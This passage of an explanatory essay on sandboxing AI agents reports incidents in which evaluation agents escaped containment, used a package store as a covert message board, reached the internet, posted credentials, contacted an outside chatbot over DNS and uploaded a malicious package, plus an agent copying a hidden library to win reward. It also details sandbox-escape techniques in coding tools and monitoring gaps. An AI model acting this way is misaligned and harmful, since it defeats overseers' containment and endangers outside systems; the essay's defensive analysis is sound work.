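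Training can carry behavior from one run to later ones, even if the runs share no storage. When a run earns a reward, training strengthens whatever behavior led to it, and that behavior becomes part of the model. In OpenAI's example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden software library found a way to copy it, submitted the copy and got the reward. The research model's training overlapped with the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. Over one of its training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply.

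### Would a properly built sandbox have held?

People who blame the configuration can cite several failures. Many agents shared a login. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, adds that OpenAI rebuilt the crashed store but left unpatched a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), thinks even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped this way from most networks. In his view, the episode surprised people only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. The Stack reports that an OpenAI engineer had recently given a talk on isolating agents in small virtual machines, while the service that bridged the boundary got too little attention.

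TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of Coder, tries to make the charge measurable. It uses a published scale on which 3 means that the kernel enforces a limit irreversibly and 4 means that the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox. It gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2, which means that software enforces the limit but an operator could change it. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had disclosed too little at the time to score most of the other parts. Coder sells workspaces for programmers and agents, so it benefits if customers conclude that they need a better sandbox. OpenHands has a similar interest, and its *Agent Sandboxing* criticizes OpenAI's setup and then recommends the company's own product.

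The commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. An agent taking a hacking test doesn't need to communicate with other agents or reach the internet. If OpenAI had given each agent a private store, filled in advance and connected to nothing, there would have been no message board and no obvious route to Hugging Face. Environments described as "isolated" should have been set up this way, and doing so requires no new theory.

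The weak point is the condition that the isolation be "properly built". The test that Schneier on Security quotes found too much exploitable software in an ordinary virtual machine, where even a simulated display is one more thing an agent can attack. A configuration that contained last year's models may not contain this year's, and the operator may learn this only when a model escapes.

Green's doubt is about agents that can't be cut off from one another. A computer worm needs a payload that takes over its host and a way to reach the next one. In a passage Willison quotes, Green argues that the package store provided both, because agents that read the text left there changed their behavior and passed the text on. He then extends the argument to the personal assistants that companies now sell, which could spread such text through email, Slack and shared documents. OpenAI's researchers have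 shown that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections, though Green knows of none outside experiments.

No sandbox setting removes that channel, because carrying messages is the assistant's job. When Ana's agent sends its note about the date fix, her colleague's agent may well be the first to read it. Even if both sandboxes work perfectly, the log lines pasted into the note can still contain an instruction. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security whose members include companies that sell AI and security products, makes the related point that a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, while separate rules have to determine what it may do there. In its example, an agent had permission to call a gym's booking service, but nothing specified whose reservation it could act on.

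I think the two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they have different agents in mind. For an evaluation like ExploitGym, the configuration argument is right, and OpenAI could have prevented the break-in with precautions people already understood. But better configuration doesn't solve the problem for agents that need to read what other agents write to be useful.

### What OpenAI changed, and what Anthropic found

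By August, OpenAI required high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. High-risk workloads could get web pages only from a cache, although OpenAI still allowed live fetching case by case for some other research. It had also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

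That may be true, but OpenAI had alerts before July too. The commentator Martin Alderson compares the June warning to Anthropic's August 31 admission that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Monitoring does not stop a run if the person who receives the alert lets the run continue.

The August controls didn't close every route. Green recounts that in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. This route, like the earlier one, was a supporting service that few people think of as a connection.

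Other measures in OpenAI's August report were still in development. The company was building tools that use its own models to test the security of its research environments, and it wanted to run these tests continuously. This is a sensible response to the problem of *C*, because the testers improve along with the agents they test. OpenAI was also building a way to halt evaluations across the company by agent type or task, and it planned alignment tests for models that only its own staff use. When the monitor of written reasoning raises a serious alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff would have been expected to pause the run after the June alert, because responders had confirmed that agents were using the store as a message board.

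The 30 minutes start only when someone receives an alert. In July, the agents were on the internet for about eleven days before OpenAI stopped the evaluation, and OpenAI took nearly all of that time to notice the problem and decide what to do. A halt also can't take back what the agents have already sent out, such as the credentials they had posted in public places. OpenAI warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

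After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had acted against real organizations, according to Willison. Anthropic's problem was partly simpler than OpenAI's, because a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left Claude with internet access. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had none, so it took the real systems it found for part of the exercise. In one case it uploaded a malicious package to Python's public package library, and 15 real systems ran it before an automated scan led to its removal.

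The misunderstanding doesn't fully explain how hard Claude worked to upload that package. Claude needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It looked for a free phone service, then tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. It eventually found a free email provider that worked. At each obstacle it looked for another route instead of stopping, much as OpenAI's agents had done when they couldn't reach a file. The package library is also a shared store open to everyone. A security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware installed this one, and the package sent credentials back to Claude.

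## Workspace files that programs outside the sandbox later run

The agent writes to an ordinary project folder, and the programmer's editor, version-control tool and build system read from it. Those programs run outside the sandbox with the programmer's full rights, and some of the files they read specify commands to run. An agent can therefore get a command run on the host by writing a file where its policy allows. This is promotion, even though nobody has decided to accept the file.

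### One file, from writing to running

Many code editors look in a project's settings for *tasks*, which are commands to run at certain moments. Suppose Ana's agent, while repairing the date function, adds a task that prints "Remember to run the date tests" whenever someone opens the project. Ana's editor allows such tasks in projects she trusts, including this one.

| Step | Who acts | With what rights |
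|---|---|---|
| 1. A command writes the task into the settings file | The agent's process | The sandbox's: this folder only, no network |
| 2. The command ends and the file stays | Nobody | None |
| 3. Ana opens the project the next morning, and the editor reads the file | The editor | Ana's full rights |
| 4. The editor runs the task, which prints the reminder | A process the editor started | Ana's full rights |

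The agent wrote the command to the file under the sandbox's limits, but the editor runs it without them. The kernel correctly allowed the write, and the editor worked as designed.

The kernel can't catch this because a process inherits its limits from its parent, and the task's parent is the editor, which was never confined. Linux also records a file's owner rather than the process that wrote it, and the owner is Ana because the agent runs under her account.

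Let *X*(*h*) be the files that an outside program *h* runs or takes orders from, and writes(*P*) the places where the agent's processes may write. Then

if writes(*P*) ∩ *X*(*h*) ≠ ∅, the agent can do through *h* whatever *h* can do

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to take over the package store before they could use its internet connection, Ana's agent doesn't have to take over the editor. The four steps would be the same if the task copied her private login key into the project instead of printing a reminder.

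### Seven cases in four coding tools

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways to get past the sandbox boundaries of Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Antigravity (Google's equivalent). All three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring handoffs from agents to programs outside the sandbox.

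| Tool | What the agent supplied | What trusted it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A change to the project's own copy of Python | The editor's Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name | The editor's Git extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | A hook, meaning a command to run at a set event | The program that runs hooks | Fixed |
| Antigravity | An editor task | The editor's task runner | Severity downgraded |
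| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Requests to a local socket | Docker's background service | Fixed |
| Codex | A Git command with a harmless name | Codex's list of safe commands | Fixed |
| Antigravity | Use of macOS features that the sandbox hadn't blocked | macOS | Severity downgraded |

The first four cases work like Ana's reminder. In the Docker case, the agent sent requests to a powerful service instead of leaving a file. In the second Codex case, the product approved a command by its name without checking what its arguments could make it do. The last case is closer to an ordinary sandbox flaw, because Antigravity's macOS profile allowed everything except a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete.

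These cases show that this can happen, but not how often it does. Google downgraded its two cases because an attacker would first have to get a developer to trust a project containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google didn't patch them, and Pillar replied that trusting such a project is an everyday risk with these tools. I think Pillar's argument is stronger, because people often use coding agents on unfamiliar projects. An agent could also write a harmful task by mistake, without an attacker.

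Pillar's chief executive, Ziv Karliner, argues in SC Media that the security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. For a coding agent, that would eventually include the machines of everyone who runs the finished software. No sandbox can cover all of those machines, so the output has to leave the sandbox at some point.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

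Sometimes the program that acts on the file is the coding tool itself. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder. In the simplest case, a programmer might download a stranger's project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings would define a hook. Claude Code would read those settings at startup and run the hook before showing the trust prompt.

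*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes what are probably the same three flaws, which the security company Check Point disclosed in February 2026. Two let a project start commands or helper programs before the trust question. The third let a project's settings redirect Claude Code's traffic, including login tokens, to a server the attacker chose.

Anthropic fixed all three by having Claude Code parse and execute project settings only after the user accepts the trust prompt. Delaying execution alone would not have stopped the redirection, because a server address isn't a command and Claude Code only had to read it and use it. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet.

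The fix makes refusing trust effective, but few people refuse. Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, says in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that an untrusted project is unusable in these tools, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic and Microsoft had declined his reports about their products' built-in browsers, citing the trust prompt. He concludes that the prompt gives users no protection at all, which is too strong, since someone who only wants to read a stranger's code can still refuse. But the answer covers the whole folder, so the consent Ana gave on Monday, before the agent wrote anything, also covers the task the agent adds on Tuesday.

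### Making configuration read-only

The simplest defense is to make some files read-only even though they lie inside the workspace. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the company's AI red team, whose job is to attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. It lists three mandatory controls:

- Block network connections except to known destinations.
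- Block writes outside the workspace.
- Block writes to configuration files wherever they are.

NVIDIA's red team allows no exceptions to the last rule, even with the user's approval, so a user who wants a change it forbids has to edit the file by hand. The team is this strict because hooks and helper programs often start outside the sandbox. If someone commits a malicious hook to a shared project, it can also affect everyone who downloads a copy.

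Codex and Claude Code protect different sets of files by default. OpenAI says Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, along with two folders for agent configuration. Claude Code's shell sandbox protects only the hooks and settings inside `.git`, but it also protects the settings folders of popular editors, shell startup files, and most of the files from which Claude Code loads its own settings and code. According to Anthropic, users can't exempt individual paths from this protection without turning off file isolation altogether.

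Both choices interfere with normal work. An agent that can't write to `.git` can't commit its changes without leaving the sandbox. Claude Code's narrower rule permits commits, but merging or switching between versions of a project fails if Git has to replace a protected file. Claude may then offer to repeat the command outside the sandbox, which is the sort of exception NVIDIA wants to rule out.

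On Linux, Claude Code protects a file that doesn't exist yet by putting an empty read-only placeholder where the file would be. If something kills the session before the placeholder is removed, it stays there, and the user's later attempts to save settings to that file fail.

The list can also miss files it was meant to cover. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime confines all of Claude Code, not just its shell commands. Anthropic warns that on Linux, the runtime builds its list of forbidden paths only at launch, so the list omits the hooks of any project the agent downloads later. On macOS, the runtime avoids this gap by checking each write as it happens. In Cursor's Git case, the rules matched a folder named `.git`, but Git can keep the same data under another name.

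### Putting the editor inside the boundary

NVIDIA also recommends running the whole editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts, including hooks and helper programs. Ana's reminder would then run under the same limits as the command that wrote it, and opening the project would no longer change what anyone is permitted to do. A *development container*, which runs the programmer's tools inside Docker, or a virtual machine can provide this sandbox.

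The editor could stay outside the sandbox if another program checked the agent's files before the editor read them. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can't open even its own workspace directly, and a separate program handles and records every read and write. Such a program could also hold a new editor task for review. Direct access would be faster, but the policy would then miss reads of sensitive files.

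Anthropic found drawbacks to putting more inside the boundary when it built Claude Cowork. At first, Cowork's local *MCP servers*, small programs that give an agent extra tools, ran inside the virtual machine. This made them hard to audit, and updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on. Some needed a database or another program on the user's computer, so they had to run on the host anyway. Anthropic moved all the servers out of the virtual machine. The virtual machine also kept the security software that companies install on employees' computers from monitoring the agent. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

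Speed is probably a smaller problem. NVIDIA says a virtual machine's overhead is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its language model.

The agent can reach anything moved inside the boundary, including any credentials. An editor is much more useful if it can log in to the team's code server, but it needs credentials to do so. OpenAI warns that if Codex's inner sandbox is off, a malicious project in a development container can steal anything there, including Codex's own credentials. A proxy that holds credentials outside the boundary, as in Claude Code's web version, keeps them from being stolen this way for the services it supports.

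The project's files still have to leave the container at some point. If the container writes to Ana's real folder, any program she runs outside the container can use the agent's files. If she pushes the code to the team's server, the build system there will run it.

### Treating returned files as untrusted input

Programs outside the sandbox could instead treat the agent's files as untrusted. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of Novee Security says each program should check its inputs again when it uses them. A coding tool might correctly classify a command as one that only reads data, but the whole sequence may still be unsafe if a later step publishes the command's output. Meged found the same problem in automated workflows built on Codex, where one stage leaves files in a shared workspace and the next loads them as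 trusted context. He advises teams to trace everything an agent can influence to any later stage that has different privileges.

Cohen and colleagues propose that tools track whether each file came from the user, the original project or the agent. When the agent creates something that the host will run automatically, the tool would ask the user for approval. In Ana's case, it would ask her about the reminder before the reminder first ran.

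This defense covers cases that a list of paths misses, but it requires other people's software to check who wrote a file. Python extensions and Git integrations long predate coding agents, so their developers had no reason to include that check. Recording who wrote what is also difficult. If Ana writes a build script and the agent changes one line, the script has two authors, and the changed line may be the only one that matters. Extra approval prompts would add to the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured. Staging the agent's writes would at least put the check in one place, before any outside program could read the files.

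For unattended runs, Anthropic currently advises users of the sandbox runtime to review the paths they left writable and, on Linux, anything the session created.

### Why the protected list can't be complete

In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, NVIDIA's red team recommends letting an agent write only to places where no other program will later execute the files. An agent that summarizes bug reports can work under this restriction, but Ana's can't, because she asked it for a function and intends to run it.

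OpenAI advises Codex users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and package installation hooks as sensitive, because other tools or people may later run them outside the sandbox. They may also run the date function and its test there. The protected list would prevent every unreviewed promotion only if it included every project file that somebody will eventually run or obey outside the sandbox. Those files include the ones Ana wants repaired, so a list that complete would stop the agent from doing its job.

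A partial list is still useful. People don't expect opening a folder to run a program, so a planted editor task can run before anyone thinks to look for it. Ordinary source code usually doesn't run until somebody chooses to run it, so Ana has a chance to read it first.

She may not take that chance, because the natural way to check a repair is to run the tests. If she doubts the agent's report and runs `pytest` in her own terminal, which isn't sandboxed, the agent's function and the agent's version of the test run with access to her private key and the network. NVIDIA points out that when an attacker can influence the input, running a command like `pytest` amounts to running whatever the attacker wants.

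Ana can avoid this by running the tests in a fresh sandbox, which would protect her key but wouldn't show that the function handles dates correctly. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance explicitly excludes inaccurate or maliciously altered output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. A function that gets leap years wrong can pass through every control on NVIDIA's list and then miscalculate customers' bills, using only the access to billing records that the company intended.

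## Cordon: holding an agent's effects until a whole task is checked

Ana's editor could run the task in the agent's file because the file was in her project as soon as the agent wrote it. Cordon, a research system that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps such a file out of the project until the agent's whole task has passed a check. It also holds outgoing messages until then. Commands still run in a sandbox with the network off by default, and Cordon adds control over what happens to their results.

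The idea comes from databases, where a *transaction* is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. For example, a bank transfer subtracts money from one account and adds it to another, and a crash between the two steps must not leave the money missing. Cordon treats everything an agent does for one delegated task as a transaction, even if the task takes many model turns and several retries. A new task, or a change in the agent's authority, starts a new transaction.

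### A key, a summary and a message

In Chen and colleagues' main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads application logs, which happen to contain an API key, and summarizes the failures. It then writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a Slack message to the on-call team. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message, once posted, may expose material derived from the key to everyone in the chat channel.

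Cordon intercepts each tool call once the agent has specified it but before it takes effect. In the *prepare* phase, the agent carries on working while Cordon collects the consequences in four places:

- The *shadow state* holds changed and deleted files outside the real workspace, as Sandlock's upper directory does.
- The *effect outbox* holds outgoing actions. Each entry records the destination, the content, where the content came from, whether anyone has authorized it, and whether it has gone out.
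- The *lineage graph* records which results came from which earlier ones.
- The *recovery log* records enough about the transaction's progress to sort things out after a crash.

For the outage, the records would look like this:

| The agent's step | What Cordon records |
|---|---|
| Reads the log | Result *L*, which contains a secret |
| Summarizes the failures | Result *S*, with a link *L* → *S* |
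| Writes the note | A new file in the shadow state |
| Prepares the Slack message | Entry *M* in the outbox, with a link *S* → *M* |

In the *validate* phase, Cordon examines all of this together. It finds the path *L* → *S* → *M* and checks whether the agent has authority to send material derived from the log to that channel. A filter that searches outgoing text for keys could miss a key that the summary had encoded or split up. Cordon's rule depends on the message's origin, so it still applies when the text is reworded.

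The last phase is *commit or abort*. If the transaction is valid, Cordon moves the staged files into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the files and cancels the messages. Under this basic protocol, a single bad message can make the agent lose good work too, since Cordon discards the note when it cancels the message. Cordon can also hold one action for a person's approval, which avoids some of these losses.

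A crash halfway through could leave some files moved and others not. Before committing, Cordon therefore writes a manifest of the staged changes, deletions and pending messages. What it does after a restart depends on how far the transaction had got:

| State at the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record of execution | Aborts |
| Partly executed | Asks for manual review, because it can't tell how far the commands got |
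| Being validated | Validates again |
| Validated, with a manifest | Finishes the commit if the files still match the manifest, and otherwise rolls back |

Messages need more care than files. If Cordon may already have sent a message, it resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

### Two histories with the same system calls

Why can't the sandbox make this decision itself? Whether an effect is acceptable can depend on every earlier event that influenced it, and also on the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the organization's policy. A sandbox receives only part of that information. Suppose Ana's project contains 300 old recordings of test runs, and compare two afternoons:

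| | History *H* | History *H′* |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Repair the date function | Delete the old recordings |
| What the agent does | Deletes the 300 recordings | Deletes the 300 recordings |
| What the kernel receives | 300 deletions in the workspace | The same 300 deletions |
| Acceptable? | No | Yes |

The policy permits deletion anywhere in the workspace, so the sandbox allows both. By Chen and colleagues' argument from the opening section, any fixed rule must get one of the two afternoons wrong, because π(*H*) = π(*H′*) and the rule therefore returns the same verdict for both.

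Making the rule random wouldn't help. If it blocks *H* with probability *p*, it also blocks *H′* with probability *p*, so it lets the harmful deletion through with probability 1 − *p* and stops the harmless one with probability *p*. These two error rates always add up to 1. Forbidding all deletion is the case *p* = 1, which protects the recordings from the agent but means Ana has to delete them herself when she wants them gone.

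Chen and colleagues tested a deletion of this kind. A cleanup command stayed inside its permitted workspace, so a sandbox would have let it run. Cordon collected the deletions in the shadow state, found more than its policy allowed, and aborted before any file was deleted from the real workspace.

A limit on the number of deletions can't distinguish Ana's two afternoons either, because both contain 300. They differ in what she asked for. Cordon's model requires validation to consult, among other things, her intent and the agent's authority, and the surest way to learn them is to ask her while the files still exist. She wouldn't need a lineage graph for this, since Sandlock's dry run would show her the same list of deletions. Checking the Slack message does require one, because the message itself may not reveal that it came from a log containing a key.

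### The commit condition and its invariants

Let *T* be the transaction, *W* its staged writes, *D* its staged deletions and *E* its outgoing effects. *C* stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at the time of the decision. Cordon's rule is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Cordon may commit a transaction only if it passes validation, all its outgoing effects are still waiting, and its file changes can still be undone. The effects must still be waiting because a check can't stop a message that has already been sent.

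Nine invariants spell out what has to hold. The main ones are easier to follow in plain words:

| Subject | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Secrets | Nothing derived from a secret reaches an unauthorized destination, however many times the agent has transformed it |
| Untrusted material | Text from an untrusted source can't justify a change to a sensitive file unless validation allows it |
| Timing | No irreversible effect goes out before commit |
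| Undoing | An abort restores every file the transaction could change |
| Coverage | Every operation with a side effect belongs to the transaction, or Cordon records it as a violation |
| Authority | The agent's permissions cover only this task, for a limited time |
| Approval | A person's approval covers one action, to one destination, within a set period |

The last rule is much narrower than a standing permission for every command that begins with `python`. The untrusted-material rule could catch an editor task planted by a stranger's project, but only if someone has listed editor settings as sensitive. The coverage rule does not prevent an effect if Cordon only records the violation.

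### Commit-or-discard before language models

Much of this design is decades old. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting long database transactions, which held up shorter ones, into a series of short transactions that each take effect immediately. If the series fails partway, the database runs *compensating transactions* to amend the completed steps, much as a travel agent cancels a hotel booking when the flight is unavailable. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this to agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds a workflow, and STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions for an undo agent to reverse. Cordon holds effects back where it can, and relies on compensation only for effects it has already released.

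In the same year, David Clark and David Wilson argued that computer security had concentrated on keeping military secrets and neglected *integrity*, which businesses needed more. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarizes their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes records only through a procedure that keeps them consistent, as when a bookkeeper's entries have to balance. Separation of duties means that the person who makes a change isn't the one who certifies it. Ana's agent fails that requirement when it edits both the function and the test. Cordon adopts the transactions and the audit trail, and validates outside the agent.

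A closer precedent for the shadow state is Alcatraz, which Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar built in 2003 for trying out untrusted programs on Linux. It redirected a program's file changes to a "modification cache" that no other process could see. When the program ended, the user got a summary of the changed files, could open them, and then committed or discarded the changes.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2005), in *One-way Isolation*, moved the method into the kernel and worked out when a commit is safe. A program in their sandbox can read the real system but can't change it. Suppose it reads a settings file at 10:00, Ana edits the file at 10:05, and she commits the program's results at 10:10. The results rest on settings that no longer exist. To prevent this, their system commits automatically only if, for every file *f* the program read,

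last change to *f* outside < first read of *f* inside

Otherwise the user can discard the results, run the program again or merge the versions by hand. The rule makes the outcome the same as if the program had run instantly at the commit. It protects consistency, but a harmful program can satisfy it as easily as a useful one.

They also described an early form of the outbox. A proxy for a service such as email could hold a program's outgoing writes until commit, but it would have to answer later reads as though the writes had already happened. They built this for files and left other services for later. Sandboxes that communicate with one another would have to commit together as one transaction, which the system didn't support either. It would have been very hard to separate the effects of OpenAI's agents this way, because they exchanged thousands of messages through a package store.

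Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Practical and Effective Sandboxing for Non-root Users*, made the procedure convenient. Their tool, Mbox, needs no administrator rights and uses seccomp to pick out the system calls it has to redirect. It copies each file path into memory that the program can't write to, which avoids the race over pointers. At the end of a run, the user can compare the changed files with the originals and choose which to commit. To detect conflicts, Mbox stores a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, when it first copies the file, and compares it with the hash of the host's version before committing.

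All of these tools leave the user to decide whether to commit the changes. *Alcatraz*, a later paper on the Stony Brook work by Liang, Sun and colleagues, acknowledges that committing requires "some systems expertise". Its example is a photo-album program that also adds an attacker's key to the file that controls remote logins. A systems administrator would spot that file in a list of changes, but a user without that expertise might not.

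*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) adapts the method to agents that try several solutions in parallel. Each attempt gets its own branch of the workspace through BranchFS, the file system that Sandlock can also use, and creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds. In the basic scheme, the first branch to succeed, for example by passing the tests, commits its changes and invalidates the others. If three agents worked on Ana's date function, the one that loosened the test would probably finish first, and its commit would invalidate a genuine repair still in progress. Aborting a branch doesn't undo its network effects either. Wang and Zheng say that a complete system would have to hold those back until commit, and they leave this for future work.

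Cordon's outbox holds an agent's effects until the whole task is checked, and its lineage graph lets a program check more than a list of files. Such systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Forty-five harmful workflows

To test Cordon, Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows that each lead an agent into a harmful effect. They crossed nine categories of existing defense with five families of risk:

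- writing to a sensitive file
- writing to a sensitive file through a command that looks routine
- sending out a secret from earlier in the session
- using a command to upload something derived from a secret
- deleting many files at once

The tasks came from areas such as coding, customer support and office work. In one case, the agent reads a setup note while investigating a checkout problem and runs the helper command the note recommends. The command quietly adds a line to a configuration file for SSH, the standard tool for remote logins. Checking the requested tool call would show only a routine helper, but Cordon captures the write the command makes.

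For comparison, Chen and colleagues built adapters modelled on existing defenses, including prompt guards, sandbox policies, output filters and monitors that read the record afterwards.

| Protection | Stopped before commit | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters for existing defenses | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The result shows that Cordon works on the problems its designers had in mind. It is much weaker evidence of how Cordon would do elsewhere, because Chen and colleagues chose the five risks to match what a transaction can detect. The test also defines violations by the same invariants that Cordon enforces. Even if the workflows were a random sample of real dangers, Cordon could get a perfect score on 45 and still miss about 6% of real dangers.

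The 14 is a total across nine different defenses, and each adapter was tested separately on the five cases in its own category. A company that used several of the defenses together might stop more. The adapters are simplified versions of the defenses. Nobody ran Codex's reviewer or Claude Code's classifier on these workflows, so the result doesn't show how those products would have performed.

A more basic gap is that all 45 workflows are harmful. The formal argument is about telling *H* from *H′*, but this test contains only *H*. A system that refused everything would also have scored 45 out of 45. A better test would pair each harmful workflow with an acceptable one that used nearly the same tool calls, and count both the harmful workflows allowed and the acceptable ones refused.

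In the Slack example, suppose the summary says only that the payment service timed out 212 times. It contains no secret, but it was derived from a log that did, so the rule about secrets blocks it unless somebody has authorized the channel. Tracing what a message was derived from is harder with a language model, because anything in its prompt can influence what it writes next. If Cordon linked every result in the prompt to every later message, reading a key once would make the rest of the task's messages suspect. Linking only the results that a later step explicitly uses could miss information the model restated in its own words. Chen and colleagues use lineage as evidence for the decision and don't claim it proves that no secret influences an output.

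### Time, rollback and harmless tasks

Cordon also stops to ask for approval, so Chen and colleagues ran the same workflows under three ways of answering:

| Setting | Mean time per workflow | Approval requests in 45 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 s | 0 |
| Every request approved | 31.4 s | 45 |
| Risky requests rejected | 23.6 s | 36 |
| A mixture | 31.1 s | 40 |

Approving everything made the workflows about 23% slower. Rejection made them 7% faster, because Cordon ended a harmful run before the agent had finished it. Excluding approval waits, all three settings were 25–28% faster than the plain agent. That saving depends on cutting harmful runs short, and most days at work have none. Cordon's own processing took 22–23% of the running time in these tests, not counting approvals. Harmless tasks would run about 30% slower if that share held and the rest of the work took as long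 as before.

When Cordon stops an effect, it can ask a person whether to allow it. Workflows averaged one approval each when every request was approved. A person who approves everything would presumably let the harm through, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Cordon can at least show that person the whole path from the log to the message, which gives them more information than a single command would.

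The rollback test used five fixed sequences in which an agent makes a mess, the system undoes it, and a check determines whether work can continue. Chen and colleagues ran each three times and compared Cordon with Git:

| Method | Median time to undo | Median differences left behind | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
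| Git reset, then clean | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands did badly, as expected, because they leave behind files that Git wasn't tracking. The method in the last row is the strongest alternative to Cordon, and it failed only where the agent had changed file permissions that Git doesn't restore. Cordon undoes changes quickly partly because it does some of the work beforehand. A full recovery, including the failed step and the check, took 179 ms with Cordon and 100–111 ms with Git. That difference is too small to notice, and the more complete cleanup is worth the extra time.

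Cordon did not lower the agent's scores on subsets of two benchmarks of ordinary tasks. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the score rose from 87.5% to 90%, which could be as little as one extra success in forty if both runs used the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, the score was 100% with and without Cordon. These results show that Cordon doesn't refuse everything. But the scores count finished tasks, so they don't measure how often Cordon interrupted harmless work, and the Terminal-Bench subset may be too easy to expose a problem, since the agent solved all of it without Cordon.

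### Tools that report too little

Cordon's guarantees cover only effects that pass through it and that it can observe. It can stage a file because it controls the file system the command uses, but it has no such control over what an unfamiliar plugin does on someone else's server. In that case, it refuses the call or records that the call crossed the boundary.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines this problem for agent systems in general. For example, an agent may send a payment for an invoice and lose the connection before the response arrives. If it pays again, the supplier may receive the money twice; if it assumes the payment succeeded, the supplier may receive nothing; and if it requests a refund, it may be asking for money it never paid. The agent can't determine what happened by reasoning, because only the payment service has a record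 of it.

A service can solve this by accepting an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets it recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. Cordon attaches such keys, but they work only if the service honors them. Trofimov and Novikov therefore credit Cordon with partial protection against duplicate effects and mistaken refunds, and don't list it as protecting against effects that a committed task needed but that never happened. They assessed Cordon's stated design and didn't test it. They also surveyed 98,291 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting tools to agents. Many carry the protocol's standard labels, but those labels can't fully express any of the properties a transaction system needs.

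Cordon also can't make two outside companies accept two messages at the same instant, though it can move local files into place as a unit. If the first message goes out and the second fails, the task is left half done. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), who describe a similar system in *Atomix*, call this a partial commit and consider it impossible to prevent from outside the services involved. Their system reports it to a human operator.

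Some effects can't wait until the end of the task. An agent negotiating a price has to send an offer before it can get a reply. Holding the offer in an outbox stops the negotiation, but releasing it means approving it before the task is finished. Withdrawing the offer later may not be enough, because the supplier may already have ordered materials. Cordon can record the effect and help compensate for it, but it can't undo what others have done in response.

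### The policy somebody has to write

The commit condition depends mostly on valid(*T*, *C*), and people have to supply *C*. They decide which files are sensitive, which channels may receive what, and how many deletions are too many. Someone also has to describe each tool to Cordon by listing what it reads, writes and sends. With a permissive policy, the Slack message is valid and Cordon delivers it. If the limit is 100 deletions, an agent that deletes 90 files in each of three separate tasks could stay under it every time.

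Atomix explicitly leaves judging a transaction's content to its users, who can attach their own check. In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 500 valid and 500 invalid irreversible messages, and it released all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. Unlike Cordon's main test, this one counts both kinds of error, but it assumes that someone has classified each action correctly and tests only whether the gate enforces those classifications.

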